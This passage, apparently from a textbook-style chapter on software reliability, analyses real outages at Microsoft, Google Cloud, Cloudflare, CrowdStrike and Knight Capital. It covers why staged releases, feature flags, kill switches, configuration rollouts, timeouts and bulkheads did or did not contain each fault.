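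Companies therefore test for the fault directly by giving processors calculations with known answers. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of test that Meta uses. One runs for minutes at a time on machines that are out of service for maintenance, and the other runs for milliseconds at a time alongside customers' work. The short tests found about 70 percent of the known faults within 15 days, and the longer ones found a further 23 percent over six months. Neither kind can cover every combination of instruction, data, temperature and voltage. Some processors also become faulty with age, so companies have to keep testing.

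### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a defect that had passed every stage of a release months earlier cut off Microsoft 365 email for much of the world. Microsoft 365 includes the email service Exchange Online, the chat and meeting service Teams and many other office programs. Connections to Exchange and many of the other services pass through servers that Microsoft calls network gateways.

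In July, Microsoft changed the Windows software on these gateways to fix an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update went through "safe deployment", reached every region over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, adds that the defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows.

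The defect caused lock contention, in which many threads wait for the same lock and work piles up. A processor with more cores runs more threads at once, so more of them compete for the lock. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that this made the newest and most powerful servers the most vulnerable.

Microsoft names three conditions that together triggered the defect:

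- Part of the gateways' capacity was out of service. The preliminary report put the share at nearly 14 percent and blamed an unrelated issue from the day before, whereas the final report blames planned maintenance. If traffic stayed the same, each remaining server had about 16 percent more work.
- Shortly after 01:00 UTC, an automatic system moved Teams traffic from a separate set of gateways to the ones that Exchange used. This added load and changed the mix of requests. Over the next 15 hours, isolated servers failed in some regions.
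- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says its systems could normally handle all three together, but this time servers began to lock up, and the outage started at 16:20 UTC. Automatic traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateways had stopped responding. If demand had stayed constant, each remaining gateway would have faced five times its usual load. Barriers between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working.

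Microsoft took about three hours to establish that the extra load was caused by the missing servers, not by increased user traffic. Engineers restarted servers, but waiting requests overwhelmed them as soon as they came back, a form of self-sustaining overload. Microsoft Teams could switch between two sets of gateways, but Exchange was too large to switch away from its own (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

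The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that engineers rolled back recent updates, but this didn't help either because the faulty one was months old. They then wrote an update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour, and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

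The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and ended at 16:10 UTC, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, says his own organisation was without email for a shorter time, nearly 18 hours. Early accounts said that no email had been lost, but the final report acknowledged that some messages never reached their recipients (Slashdot, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*, 2026). For a user cut off throughout, the outage equalled 27 years of the downtime allowed under a 99.99 percent availability target.

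This incident was closer to a normal accident in Perrow's sense than the CrowdStrike update was. At least two failures interacted, the July defect and the broken barriers between regions, and the load that linked them came from systems working as designed. The incident also supports Dulac and colleagues' point that working parts can combine unsafely, since moving Teams traffic and redirecting users away from failed servers are both ordinary ways to keep a service running.

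### Which stage could have caught it

The laboratory load test had the best chance of catching the defect, because it was the only stage that could put a server under extreme load without harming customers. Microsoft ran it on older, weaker hardware because it reasonably expected a new version to fail there first, but this defect appeared first on newer, more powerful servers. The simulated traffic also differed from what the gateways later received. A test on the newest servers, with Exchange's configuration and the combined traffic of Exchange and Teams, would probably have exposed the lock contention.

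The canary and the later waves were much less likely to detect the fault. They used real servers and real traffic, but the three conditions apparently didn't coincide during those weeks. Even if the conditions had coincided, an early wave might have lost only a few servers, and unchanged servers would have taken over their traffic. That would have been a good outcome, provided somebody investigated why the servers had failed.

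The bake would have had to last more than three months to detect the fault. If the dangerous combination occurs at random, once every 120 days on average, a two-week bake has an 11 percent chance of including it. A bake would have to last about a year for that chance to reach 95 percent.

The last opportunity to detect the fault came on the day itself, during the 15 hours when isolated servers were failing. By then, every gateway was running the July version, so there was no control group. Engineers could still have compared new hardware with old, or looked at what had changed since the Teams traffic arrived. But scattered server failures are routine in a system of this size, so the warning may have been less clear than it seems in hindsight.

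### Remedies and their gaps

The most direct remedy for gray failure is to check the system from the user's side. A test program can send an email every minute and confirm that it arrives, which exercises far more of the system than checking whether a server is running. Azure runs artificial workloads of this kind and lets customers report harm through an API. Where privacy rules prevent it from looking inside customers' virtual machines, Azure estimates harm from outside, for example by measuring how long an update freezes the network.

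Huang and Li also describe Panorama, a tool that modifies programs to report errors they encounter when interacting with other programs. It detected the ZooKeeper failure and slowed requests by less than 3 percent. All of these checks cover only the functions that somebody thought to test or that users happen to use. A test email would most likely have arrived normally on the morning of 12 November, because the gateways hadn't yet reached the load at which they failed.

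A team can catch wrong answers that cause no errors by sending copies of the same requests to the old and new versions and comparing the replies. This needs roughly twice the computing power, and it is awkward for requests that have side effects, because the copy could charge a customer a second time. Many differences are also harmless, such as a new timestamp, and engineers have to filter them out.

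If both sides of a comparison share a fault, they will agree on the wrong answer. Hochschild and colleagues found a core that encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it. A check on that core passed, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. The comparison therefore has to run on separate hardware to detect this kind of fault.

A full-scale load test is the obvious way to find defects that surface under load. Teams can also test in production by sending increasing amounts of real traffic to a few servers until they reach their limit, which uses the true mix of requests but puts some customers at risk. The number of combinations to test is a bigger problem. Five generations of hardware, four traffic mixes, three levels of missing capacity and three levels of load make 180 tests, which would take 15 days at two hours each. Teams have to choose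 which tests to run, and Microsoft's choice of weak hardware shows that a sensible rule for choosing can leave out an important case.

Longer bake times help with slow faults, though looking for a trend is often better than waiting for the damage. Azure's RESIN system finds memory leaks by grouping machines by how much memory a given program uses on each, say 50 to 100 megabytes. It raises an alarm when the number of machines in a group rises more than three standard deviations above its average. Counting machines smooths out the noise from customers' changing workloads. Huang and Li report that restarts caused by low memory fell 41-fold. Looking for trends doesn't help with lock contention that appears only above a certain load, because it doesn't produce one.

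A team could also preserve a control group by keeping the old version on, say, 10 percent of its servers for several months after a release. This would delay security fixes on those servers and require the team to run two versions at once. It also wouldn't have kept Exchange working by itself, because if the other 90 percent of servers had failed and all their traffic had moved to the old ones, the old servers would have received ten times their normal load.

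Some latent defects will get through all of these checks, so much depends on how quickly engineers can repair the damage. Microsoft has declared a "Code Red" drive to improve how it prevents and responds to major failures, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, adds that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats during the outage because the data they needed was scattered across internal systems. The company now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using AI agents to search that data. Meeting that target would have cut the harm by a factor of about 24. But faster diagnosis won't be enough if engineers must still write and install an update before they can turn off months-old code.

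## Feature flags and kill switches

A feature flag is a setting that turns installed code on or off, for everyone or for chosen users. Flags let engineers turn off a faulty function without installing an update, and install new code before they start using it. A kill switch is a flag for turning off a function quickly in an emergency.

Facebook was early to separate deploying code from releasing it. In a talk published by LaunchDarkly, which sells a feature flag service, a Facebook engineer said the company's release engineers "never wanted to tie a code push to a future release".

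### How a flag works

In the program, a flag is an ordinary conditional. Suppose a shop wants its order confirmation emails to include a link for cancelling the order, an example from Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. The code might look like this:

```
if flag_is_on("cancel-link", customer):
    send_email_with_cancel_link()
else:
    send_old_email()
```

A small library inside the program works out the answer to the first line. It gets its rules from a flag service, where engineers set rules such as "on for staff and for 5 percent of other customers". Calling the service for every email would add a delay and a critical dependency, so the library keeps a local copy of the rules and applies them itself. Unleash's *Gradual rollout* describes this arrangement for programs on servers. The flag service belongs to the control plane, and the local copy to the data plane.

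The library chooses the 5 percent with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Spotify's *Feature Flags* gives an example with 1,000 buckets, numbered 0 to 999. The library hashes the customer's identifier and divides the result by 1,000, and the remainder is the customer's bucket. A 5 percent rollout covers buckets 0 to 49, so a customer in bucket 37 gets the link from the start. When the rollout grows to 25 percent, that customer keeps the link and a customer in bucket 180 gets it for the first time. This avoids the trouble caused when one user's requests alternate between old and new versions. If the library has no stable identifier to hash, it assigns a bucket at random each time, and the feature may appear and disappear for the same customer.

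The hash also includes the flag's name or some other added text, so that each flag selects a different group. Otherwise the same customers would be the first to try every new feature. Unleash's *Stickiness* points out that if a team cuts a rollout from 25 percent to zero and later returns it to 25 percent, the same customers get the feature again. After a failed launch, those customers will also be the first to get the second attempt, unless the team changes the added text.

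### One launch, from off to removal

The shop first installs the new code with the flag off everywhere. The release goes through its canary and waves as usual, but these stages only test whether the code does harm while it is switched off. The team then turns the flag on for its own staff, and then for a small share of customers. In the documentation for its flag service, Cloudflare suggests starting at 5 percent, watching errors, delays and user feedback, and continuing to 25, 50 and 100 percent.

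The customers without the link make a good control group. Both groups use the same machines and the same version of the program, so differences in uptime or caches don't distort the comparison. But because they share machines, new code that crashes the whole program also hurts customers whose flag is off. A server that handles requests from 100 customers has a 99.4 percent chance of serving at least one from the 5 percent group, so a crashing bug would soon take down nearly every server. A flag limits the damage from such a bug only if the team turns it on by region or by group of machines.

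Once the link has worked for all customers for a while, the team deletes the conditional and the old email code, installs the new version everywhere, and only then deletes the flag from the service. If the team deleted the flag first, programs would look for a flag that no longer exists and use whatever default the programmer wrote, probably "off".

### Turning off a flag or redeploying old code

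Turning off a flag is usually much faster than redeploying the old version. Running programs only have to receive a new value, which can take seconds, while a redeployment has to install the old version and restart every program, usually in batches. Teams can also turn off a flag months after a release, if nobody has removed it. By then, few could go back to the old version without losing everything they have added since.

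Turning off a flag disables one feature and leaves the rest of the release in place, including any security fixes. Redeploying the previous version reverses the whole release. This helps when nobody knows which change is at fault or when the faulty change has no flag, but it also removes changes that work. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, notes that some changes are hard to flag, such as a large rewrite with no separate pieces to switch.

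Turning off a flag doesn't repair data any more than a rollback does. Orders that customers cancelled by mistake stay cancelled.

### When the flag service is unreachable

A program should keep working with the last flag values it received. If it has just started and has none, it should use a default written in the code. LaunchDarkly's libraries do this, according to the company's notice about an outage on 10 July 2026, *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026).

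A program that restarts during an outage of the flag service uses each flag's default value. "Off" is the right default for a feature at the start of its launch, but a year later it would send every user of the restarted program back to code that nobody has run for months. If engineers have used a kill switch to turn off a harmful function whose default is "on", the restart will turn it on again. Saving the last known values to disk prevents this, at least on machines whose disks survive a restart.

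Cached values keep a program running, but they don't let anyone change a flag. On 20 October 2025, a large AWS outage left many LaunchDarkly customers unable to log in and manage their flags, when some of them probably wanted to turn features off. LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* reports that the company then made a change to reduce the load on its web application. The change sent traffic along an old route with empty caches, and customers' programs retried so often that they overwhelmed the service. The connection error rate for programs on servers reached about 99 percent worldwide.

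In the July 2026 outage, some programs stopped trying to reconnect, and customers had to restart them. Until they restarted them, turning off a flag in the restored web application would not have affected those programs. A kill switch therefore needs a way for machines to confirm that they have received the new value.

### Combinations nobody has tested

Each independent on/off flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so n flags allow 2ⁿ. Ten flags allow 1,024 and 20 allow 1,048,576. At one minute per test, testing every configuration of 20 flags would take about two years.

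Hodgson considers the number of possible flag combinations less alarming than it sounds, because most flags don't affect each other. He recommends testing the current production settings with the flags about to launch turned on, then the same settings with those flags off, and perhaps a configuration with every flag on. Teams can also test pairs of flags with only a few configurations. For 20 flags, eight well-chosen configurations include every on/off combination of any two. These tests can still miss faults that occur only when three or more flags have particular settings.

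Gradual rollouts reveal few of these interactions early. Two independent flags at 5 percent are both on for only 0.25 percent of users, so a fault that needs both may not show up until the rollouts have grown. Hodgson's short list also leaves out old kill switches, because it varies only the flags about to launch. If a switch has been on for years, its "off" setting may go untested until someone needs it in an emergency.

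The simplest remedy is to have fewer flags. Hodgson thinks a release flag should generally last no more than a week or two, although a few kill switches may stay almost indefinitely. Some teams schedule the removal when they create the flag, or give it an expiry date. Others add a "time bomb" that fails a test or stops the program from starting once the date has passed. Failing a test is sensible, but refusing to start is riskier because a forgotten flag could prevent engineers from restarting a service during an outage. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends checking a flag only where users enter the new feature, which leaves fewer conditionals to delete.

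### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on trades that its software made in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code in place. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counting to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

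In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, which was sent with each order. Knight copied the code to a few servers a day from 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked. The staged release didn't reveal the mistake because the exchange's programme had no live orders until it opened on 1 August.

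When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router.

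While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This restored the flag's old meaning, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Removing the flag from incoming orders would have been safe on all eight servers, because neither function would have run. The SEC concluded that a check by a second person could have prevented the accident. A new flag name would probably have prevented it too, because the eighth server would have had no code that responded to it.

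### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added new quota checks to it and released them region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed around the world. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

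The new checks had a kill switch, which Google calls a red button, but no feature flag to turn them on gradually. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the red button ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and completed the rollout within 40. The button worked, but half an hour is a long time for an emergency control. In the largest regions, the restarting programs then overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

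Google says that with a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging". Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault didn't appear in production for two weeks. His doubt seems justified, because a flag would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the flag was on in just a few places. If Google had finished turning the flag on by 11 June, the same policy would have crashed every region the next day. Congdon's safer conclusion is that kill switches are necessary but not sufficient, and that teams have to exercise new code gradually. Here that would have meant sending test policies, including malformed ones, through the new checks at each stage.

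### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

In Cloudflare's case, the kill switch itself set off the outage. To protect customers against a newly disclosed security flaw, the company was gradually releasing a change that let its firewall examine up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at the time, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a configuration system that reaches all servers within seconds.

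Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The program correctly skipped the rule, but a later step failed when it tried to read the rule's results from an object that didn't exist. The error had been in the code for years. It affected customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 percent of the company's web traffic. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes, and the outage ended after 25 minutes.

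Hochstein favours kill switches, but argues in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore fail in new ways. Perrow made the same objection to safety devices, and the Cloudflare outage is a good example of the problem.

### What a kill switch needs

Engineers need to use a kill switch regularly on every kind of function it may have to stop. Cloudflare had used its switch successfully before, but not in this way. A team can practise by turning off each function for a small share of users at a quiet hour, with people watching. One online retailer that Hodgson advised turned off many non-essential features just before popular product launches, which reduced the load and tested the switches in real use.

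A kill switch should depend on as little as possible, and above all not on the system it is supposed to stop. During Google's outage, the company couldn't post its first public report for about an hour because its status page was down too. A setting that engineers can change directly on the machines, without the flag service or the usual login system, is a useful backup, but engineers need to practice using it regularly too.

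Finally, engineers need a way to apply a kill switch in stages when the case isn't urgent. Cloudflare's testing tool was harming nobody, so its engineers could have turned it off on 1 percent of servers first. By the formula for expected harm, the outage was equivalent to seven minutes of full outage (28 percent × 25 minutes). Limited to 1 percent of servers, it would have been equivalent to about four seconds. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually by default, as described in its *Code Orange Fail Small complete*.

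In an emergency, using a kill switch in stages prolongs the original fault. Suppose the switch has a 1 percent chance of causing a full 25-minute outage, an expected loss of 0.25 minutes, and a five-minute first stage would prevent nearly all of that loss. The stage is then worth the delay if the original fault affects fewer than 5 percent of users. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while trading and should have stopped all eight servers at once.

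## Configuration and data that reach every machine at once

The policy that crashed Google's Service Control and the kill switch that set off Cloudflare's December outage both spread through systems that update every server within seconds. Many companies run such a system alongside a much slower one for releasing code. *Code Orange* (2025) reports that Cloudflare released a new version of a program first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, whereas a changed setting reached 90 percent of servers within seconds.

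### Why settings travel faster than code

Some changes need to take effect quickly. When attackers start using a new technique, a security company wants a rule against it on every machine before the attackers use it widely. A website owner who moves to a new server needs visitors to be sent there, and an administrator who revokes a stolen password can't wait a week for that to take effect. Customers also make many of these changes themselves and expect to see the result quickly.

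Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for other companies at more than 210 sites worldwide and forwards it to their servers. In 2025 it rolled out changes at three speeds, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025). New code took two to three weeks to reach every site. Threat data, such as lists of attack signatures, went out daily with more than 12 hours of bake time. Customers' own settings took 5 to 10 minutes, and these settings led to both of the service's outages in October 2025.

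New data can send old code down a path it has never taken, as Google's policy with blank fields did. When code is released in stages but settings reach every machine quickly, that path is first tested on all the machines at once. This arrangement treats settings as safer than code and brings back the coupling that staged releases removed.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike released the sensor's code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out the detection rules separately and without stages, and the choice of version didn't apply to them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) correctly describes these rules as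 "configuration data" and not code, but the sensor interprets them inside the kernel, so a bad rule can crash the computer.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four rules in production all had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. A separate program, the Content Validator, was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. The sensor then tried to read past the end of its input list, and Windows crashed.

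CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, though many belonged to large organisations. Withdrawing the file didn't repair them, because the sensor loads early in startup and many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Somebody had to delete the bad file from those computers by hand. About 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

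Loading the file on one Windows test machine would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had done this for the first rule of the type but relied on the validator for later ones. The tests for Microsoft's hardware certification also missed the fault, because they covered each sensor version only with the rules that existed when it was tested.

CrowdStrike blames the outage on a combination of the mismatched count, a missing check in the sensor and a missing test. This makes the outage somewhat more like a normal accident than the phrase "bad update" suggests, although all three flaws concern the same field.

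### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Microsoft rolled out its customers' settings gradually, but waited only about a minute between stages. Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reprints the company's review of what happened. Several valid customer changes passed through two different versions of the control plane, which together produced settings that the servers couldn't process safely. The settings reached a pre-production stage at 15:36 UTC and most of the world by 15:39. The servers accepted them and reported themselves healthy.

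The crash came about five minutes after the new settings loaded, when a background task cleaned up the previous ones. Pre-production crashed at 15:41, and every site had crashed by 15:45. The health check tested for the right fault but ended before the crash. An automatic system blocked further changes at 15:43, when most sites already had the bad change.

Because the rollout had looked successful, Microsoft's software had also saved the bad settings as the "last known good" copy, the one meant for rollbacks. Engineers removed the faulty settings from the latest copy by hand rather than use an older one, and began sending out the corrected copy at 17:40, two hours after the crashes began. Each server then had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, because another defect had made its local copies unusable. This took about 4.5 hours (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues,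 *Azure Front Door*, 2026), and the outage lasted nearly 8.5 hours.

Microsoft restored Azure's own management portal sooner by switching it to a route that avoided Front Door. It now advises customers with critical services to prepare a second route too.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that it uses. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file from a database query every five minutes and sent it to every server.

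On 18 November, a change in database permissions made the query return duplicate entries, because the query didn't specify a database. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that handles customers' traffic had reserved memory for 200. The new file had more than 200, according to Cloudflare (2025), and the program crashed because it couldn't handle an oversized file. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit these numbers.

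The limit was meant to stop one function from taking too much of a server's memory. But every server had the same limit and received the same file, so they all reached the limit at the same time. Cloudflare had checked files from its own systems less strictly than input from users.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

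The database change was going out gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that had the change, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staging the change did not protect customers, because any updated part could produce a file for the whole network. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers restored an older file.

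### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes. Cloudflare advertises these prefixes to other networks so that they can route the traffic. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare staff did it by hand. Cloudflare automated the job as part of Fail Small, the reliability programme it had started after the November and December outages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes the irony that work meant to improve reliability contributed to the February outage.

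The new job was supposed to request prefixes awaiting deletion from the address system. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reproduces the faulty line, which named the filter "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix, and the job began deleting them. The code had passed review, and engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but they had not tested the job running by itself.

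In 50 minutes, the job withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought, or 25 percent. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in about three and a quarter hours. The damage was limited because the job worked through its list gradually and an engineer found and stopped it.

Recovery depended on how much each customer had lost. Those who had lost only the advertisement could turn it back on in Cloudflare's dashboard. Others had also lost the settings that link their addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send these to every server again. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service was cut off for about 3 hours and 15 minutes, tried the dashboard and found its prefixes locked. The last prefixes came back at 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first withdrawals. (Tuber and Trumic give a total an hour longer than their own timeline does.)

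### Staging configuration

All three companies now stage more of these changes. CrowdStrike sends new rules to a canary and then to successive rings, with bake time in between, and lets customers decide when and where to accept them. Microsoft added stages and lengthened the waits, which raised the time to roll out a customer's change to about 45 minutes, though this had fallen to 20 minutes by March 2026.

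Snapstone, Cloudflare's system for gradual configuration changes, automatically reverses a change if the servers' health gets worse. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a single setting like the one in December. On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that Fail Small was complete. Internal changes now go out in stages "in most cases", so some still skip the stages. Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages, but makes no such claim about February.

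The claim about November is easy to believe, because the oversized file caused crashes almost at once. Testing each new file on a few servers for a minute would have stopped the bad files, let the good ones through, and left four minutes before the next file. On Azure, the first stage would have had to last more than five minutes. Microsoft avoided that wait by doing the clean-up while the server loads the new settings instead of afterwards. A bad setting can now be detected within 10 seconds, so the later stages can start sooner.

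### Testing a file in the program that will use it

CrowdStrike's validator relied on a written description of what the sensor would accept, and the description was wrong. Loading the file in the program that will use it is safer. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, and the sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it.

Microsoft tests each new setting on every Front Door server with a separate process called Food Taster, which serves no customers. The main process loads the setting only if Food Taster has loaded it successfully. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out a deliberately faulty setting. Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected.

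Testing on a process that serves no customers may miss faults that appear only under real traffic. It also can't catch an instruction that is valid but mistaken. Withdrawing a prefix is a normal operation, so Cloudflare's servers could have passed such a test in February and still carried out every deletion.

### Keeping the last good version

A saved copy is useful only if it predates the fault. If a fault takes five minutes to cause a failure, a copy made after four minutes may already contain the fault. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of different ages. Microsoft's engineers can now return to any earlier version with one click, and some of the company's critical services can use a separate set of servers that run on day-old settings.

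The copies must also survive a crash. Front Door used to discard all of a server's stored settings after some failures, but now it discards only the settings of a customer whose file fails to load. In March 2026, recovering from a serious crash took about an hour, and Microsoft was aiming to cut that to less than 10 minutes by loading the busiest customers first.

Stored settings helped during another Azure incident on 30 September 2026, described in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Some network gateways restarted and couldn't fetch their settings from an overloaded control plane. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they used the copies on their own disks and reconnected. That was a long delay, given that the copies were already on the machines. The overload had begun when a temporary ban on updates expired and a large number of gateways resumed updating at once. A pause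 can therefore undo a staged rollout if every machine resumes updating on the same date.

Cloudflare's new rule is to "fail stale", which means rejecting an unreadable file and continuing to use the old one. If there is no old one, the program has to either fail open, serving the request without the missing function, or fail closed, refusing the request. Bot detection should fail open, because a few extra bots do less harm than an outage. A permission check should usually fail closed, since otherwise anyone who could crash the check could get in. Old data is also riskier for permission checks, because last week's list may include an employee who has since been dismissed.

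### Caps on automated changes

The February outage needed a different remedy, a cap on how much one job may change before a person approves more. Suppose Cloudflare had let the job withdraw only 1 percent of customers' prefixes, or 43. At 22 withdrawals a minute, the job would have reached the cap in about two minutes, and the outage would have affected 43 prefixes instead of 1,100.

Cloudflare planned a similar safeguard after the outage. Its monitoring would stop changes from the address database from being applied if it detected withdrawals that were too fast or too broad. The company also planned to put snapshots between that database and the network, so that engineers could quickly restore an earlier state, and to adopt a stricter request format that would make a missing value easier to detect.

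A cap has to count the effects of a job, because a single command can delete everything. It should also cover all jobs together, because many small ones could do the same damage. When a large change is correct, such as when a big customer leaves, someone has to approve it. If this happens every day, people will probably start approving requests without reading them. A cap also treats all prefixes alike, although one of the 43 might belong to a hospital.

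### A slow default and a guarded fast path

The main objection to staging these changes is that delay helps attackers. When Front Door took 45 minutes to apply a change, a customer under attack had to wait that long for a new firewall rule to take effect everywhere. CrowdStrike argues that its defences have to change as fast as the attacks do.

This is a good reason to have a fast path, but not to send everything along it. CrowdStrike's rule was part of "regular operations" and collected data on possible new techniques. Cloudflare produced a new bot file every five minutes whether or not the bots had changed, and its February job was a routine clean-up. None of these was an emergency. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

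A better design stages every change by default and keeps a fast path for emergencies. The fast path can be limited to a few kinds of change that engineers have rehearsed, such as blocking an address or restoring an earlier file. It can require a second person's approval, and it can still include a very small canary. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines so reliably that a first stage of 1,000 would have been enough to reveal the fault. Waiting ten minutes before the next stage would have limited the damage to roughly 1,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

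Above all, the fast path should shorten the waits without skipping the checks. Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked some faulty settings, but on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the service's larger outage, engineers bypassed it while cleaning up by hand. The settings spread and disrupted about 6 percent of the service in Europe and 16 percent in Africa. Microsoft now puts maintenance work through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

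## Timeouts, retries, circuit breakers and bulkheads

Even when nobody has changed anything, a fault can also spread because programs wait for a slow dependency. Christensen (2012), in *Performance and Fault Tolerance for the Netflix API*, warns that a slow dependency is far worse than one that fails outright. Waiting for a slow reply ties up the caller's threads, memory and connections, which an error would free at once.

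### How one slow dependency stops a service

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of requests a service has to hold at once:

requests in progress = arrival rate × time each request takes

Suppose a shop's web server has 200 threads, each handling one request at a time. It gets 400 requests a second, which normally take 0.05 seconds each. Of these, 100 are for product pages, which fetch customer reviews from another service. The product pages occupy 100 × 0.05 = 5 threads and the other pages occupy 15, so 180 are idle.

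Then the reviews service slows down, and each product page takes 5 seconds. Product pages now need 500 threads. They take up idle threads at about 100 a second, so the pool runs out in about two seconds. The server then has 200 threads for work that needs 515, and it rejects about 61 percent of all requests. Most of the rejected requests are for pages that don't show reviews, such as the checkout.

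Christensen describes a 2012 case from Netflix in which a backend's median response time rose from under 100 milliseconds to more than a second, and the slowest tenth of its replies took over ten seconds. The waiting calls used up all the server's resources, and it rejected more than 80 percent of requests.

Programs that don't keep a thread waiting for each request have the same problem. FullContact's *Dealing with failure in a distributed system* points out that every hung call holds other resources, such as a network connection, and these run out too.

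The outcome is often worse than this arithmetic suggests. Little's law uses long-term averages, but in practice the quantities in it affect each other (Brooker, 2018, *Telling Stories About Little's Law*). When more requests are in progress, they compete for locks and each takes longer. Slow replies also make callers retry, which raises the arrival rate.

### Bulkheads

A bulkhead is a fixed division of resources such as threads or connections, so that one user or dependency can't exhaust them all. The name comes from the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. Michael Nygard popularized the idea among programmers in his book *Release It!* (2007).

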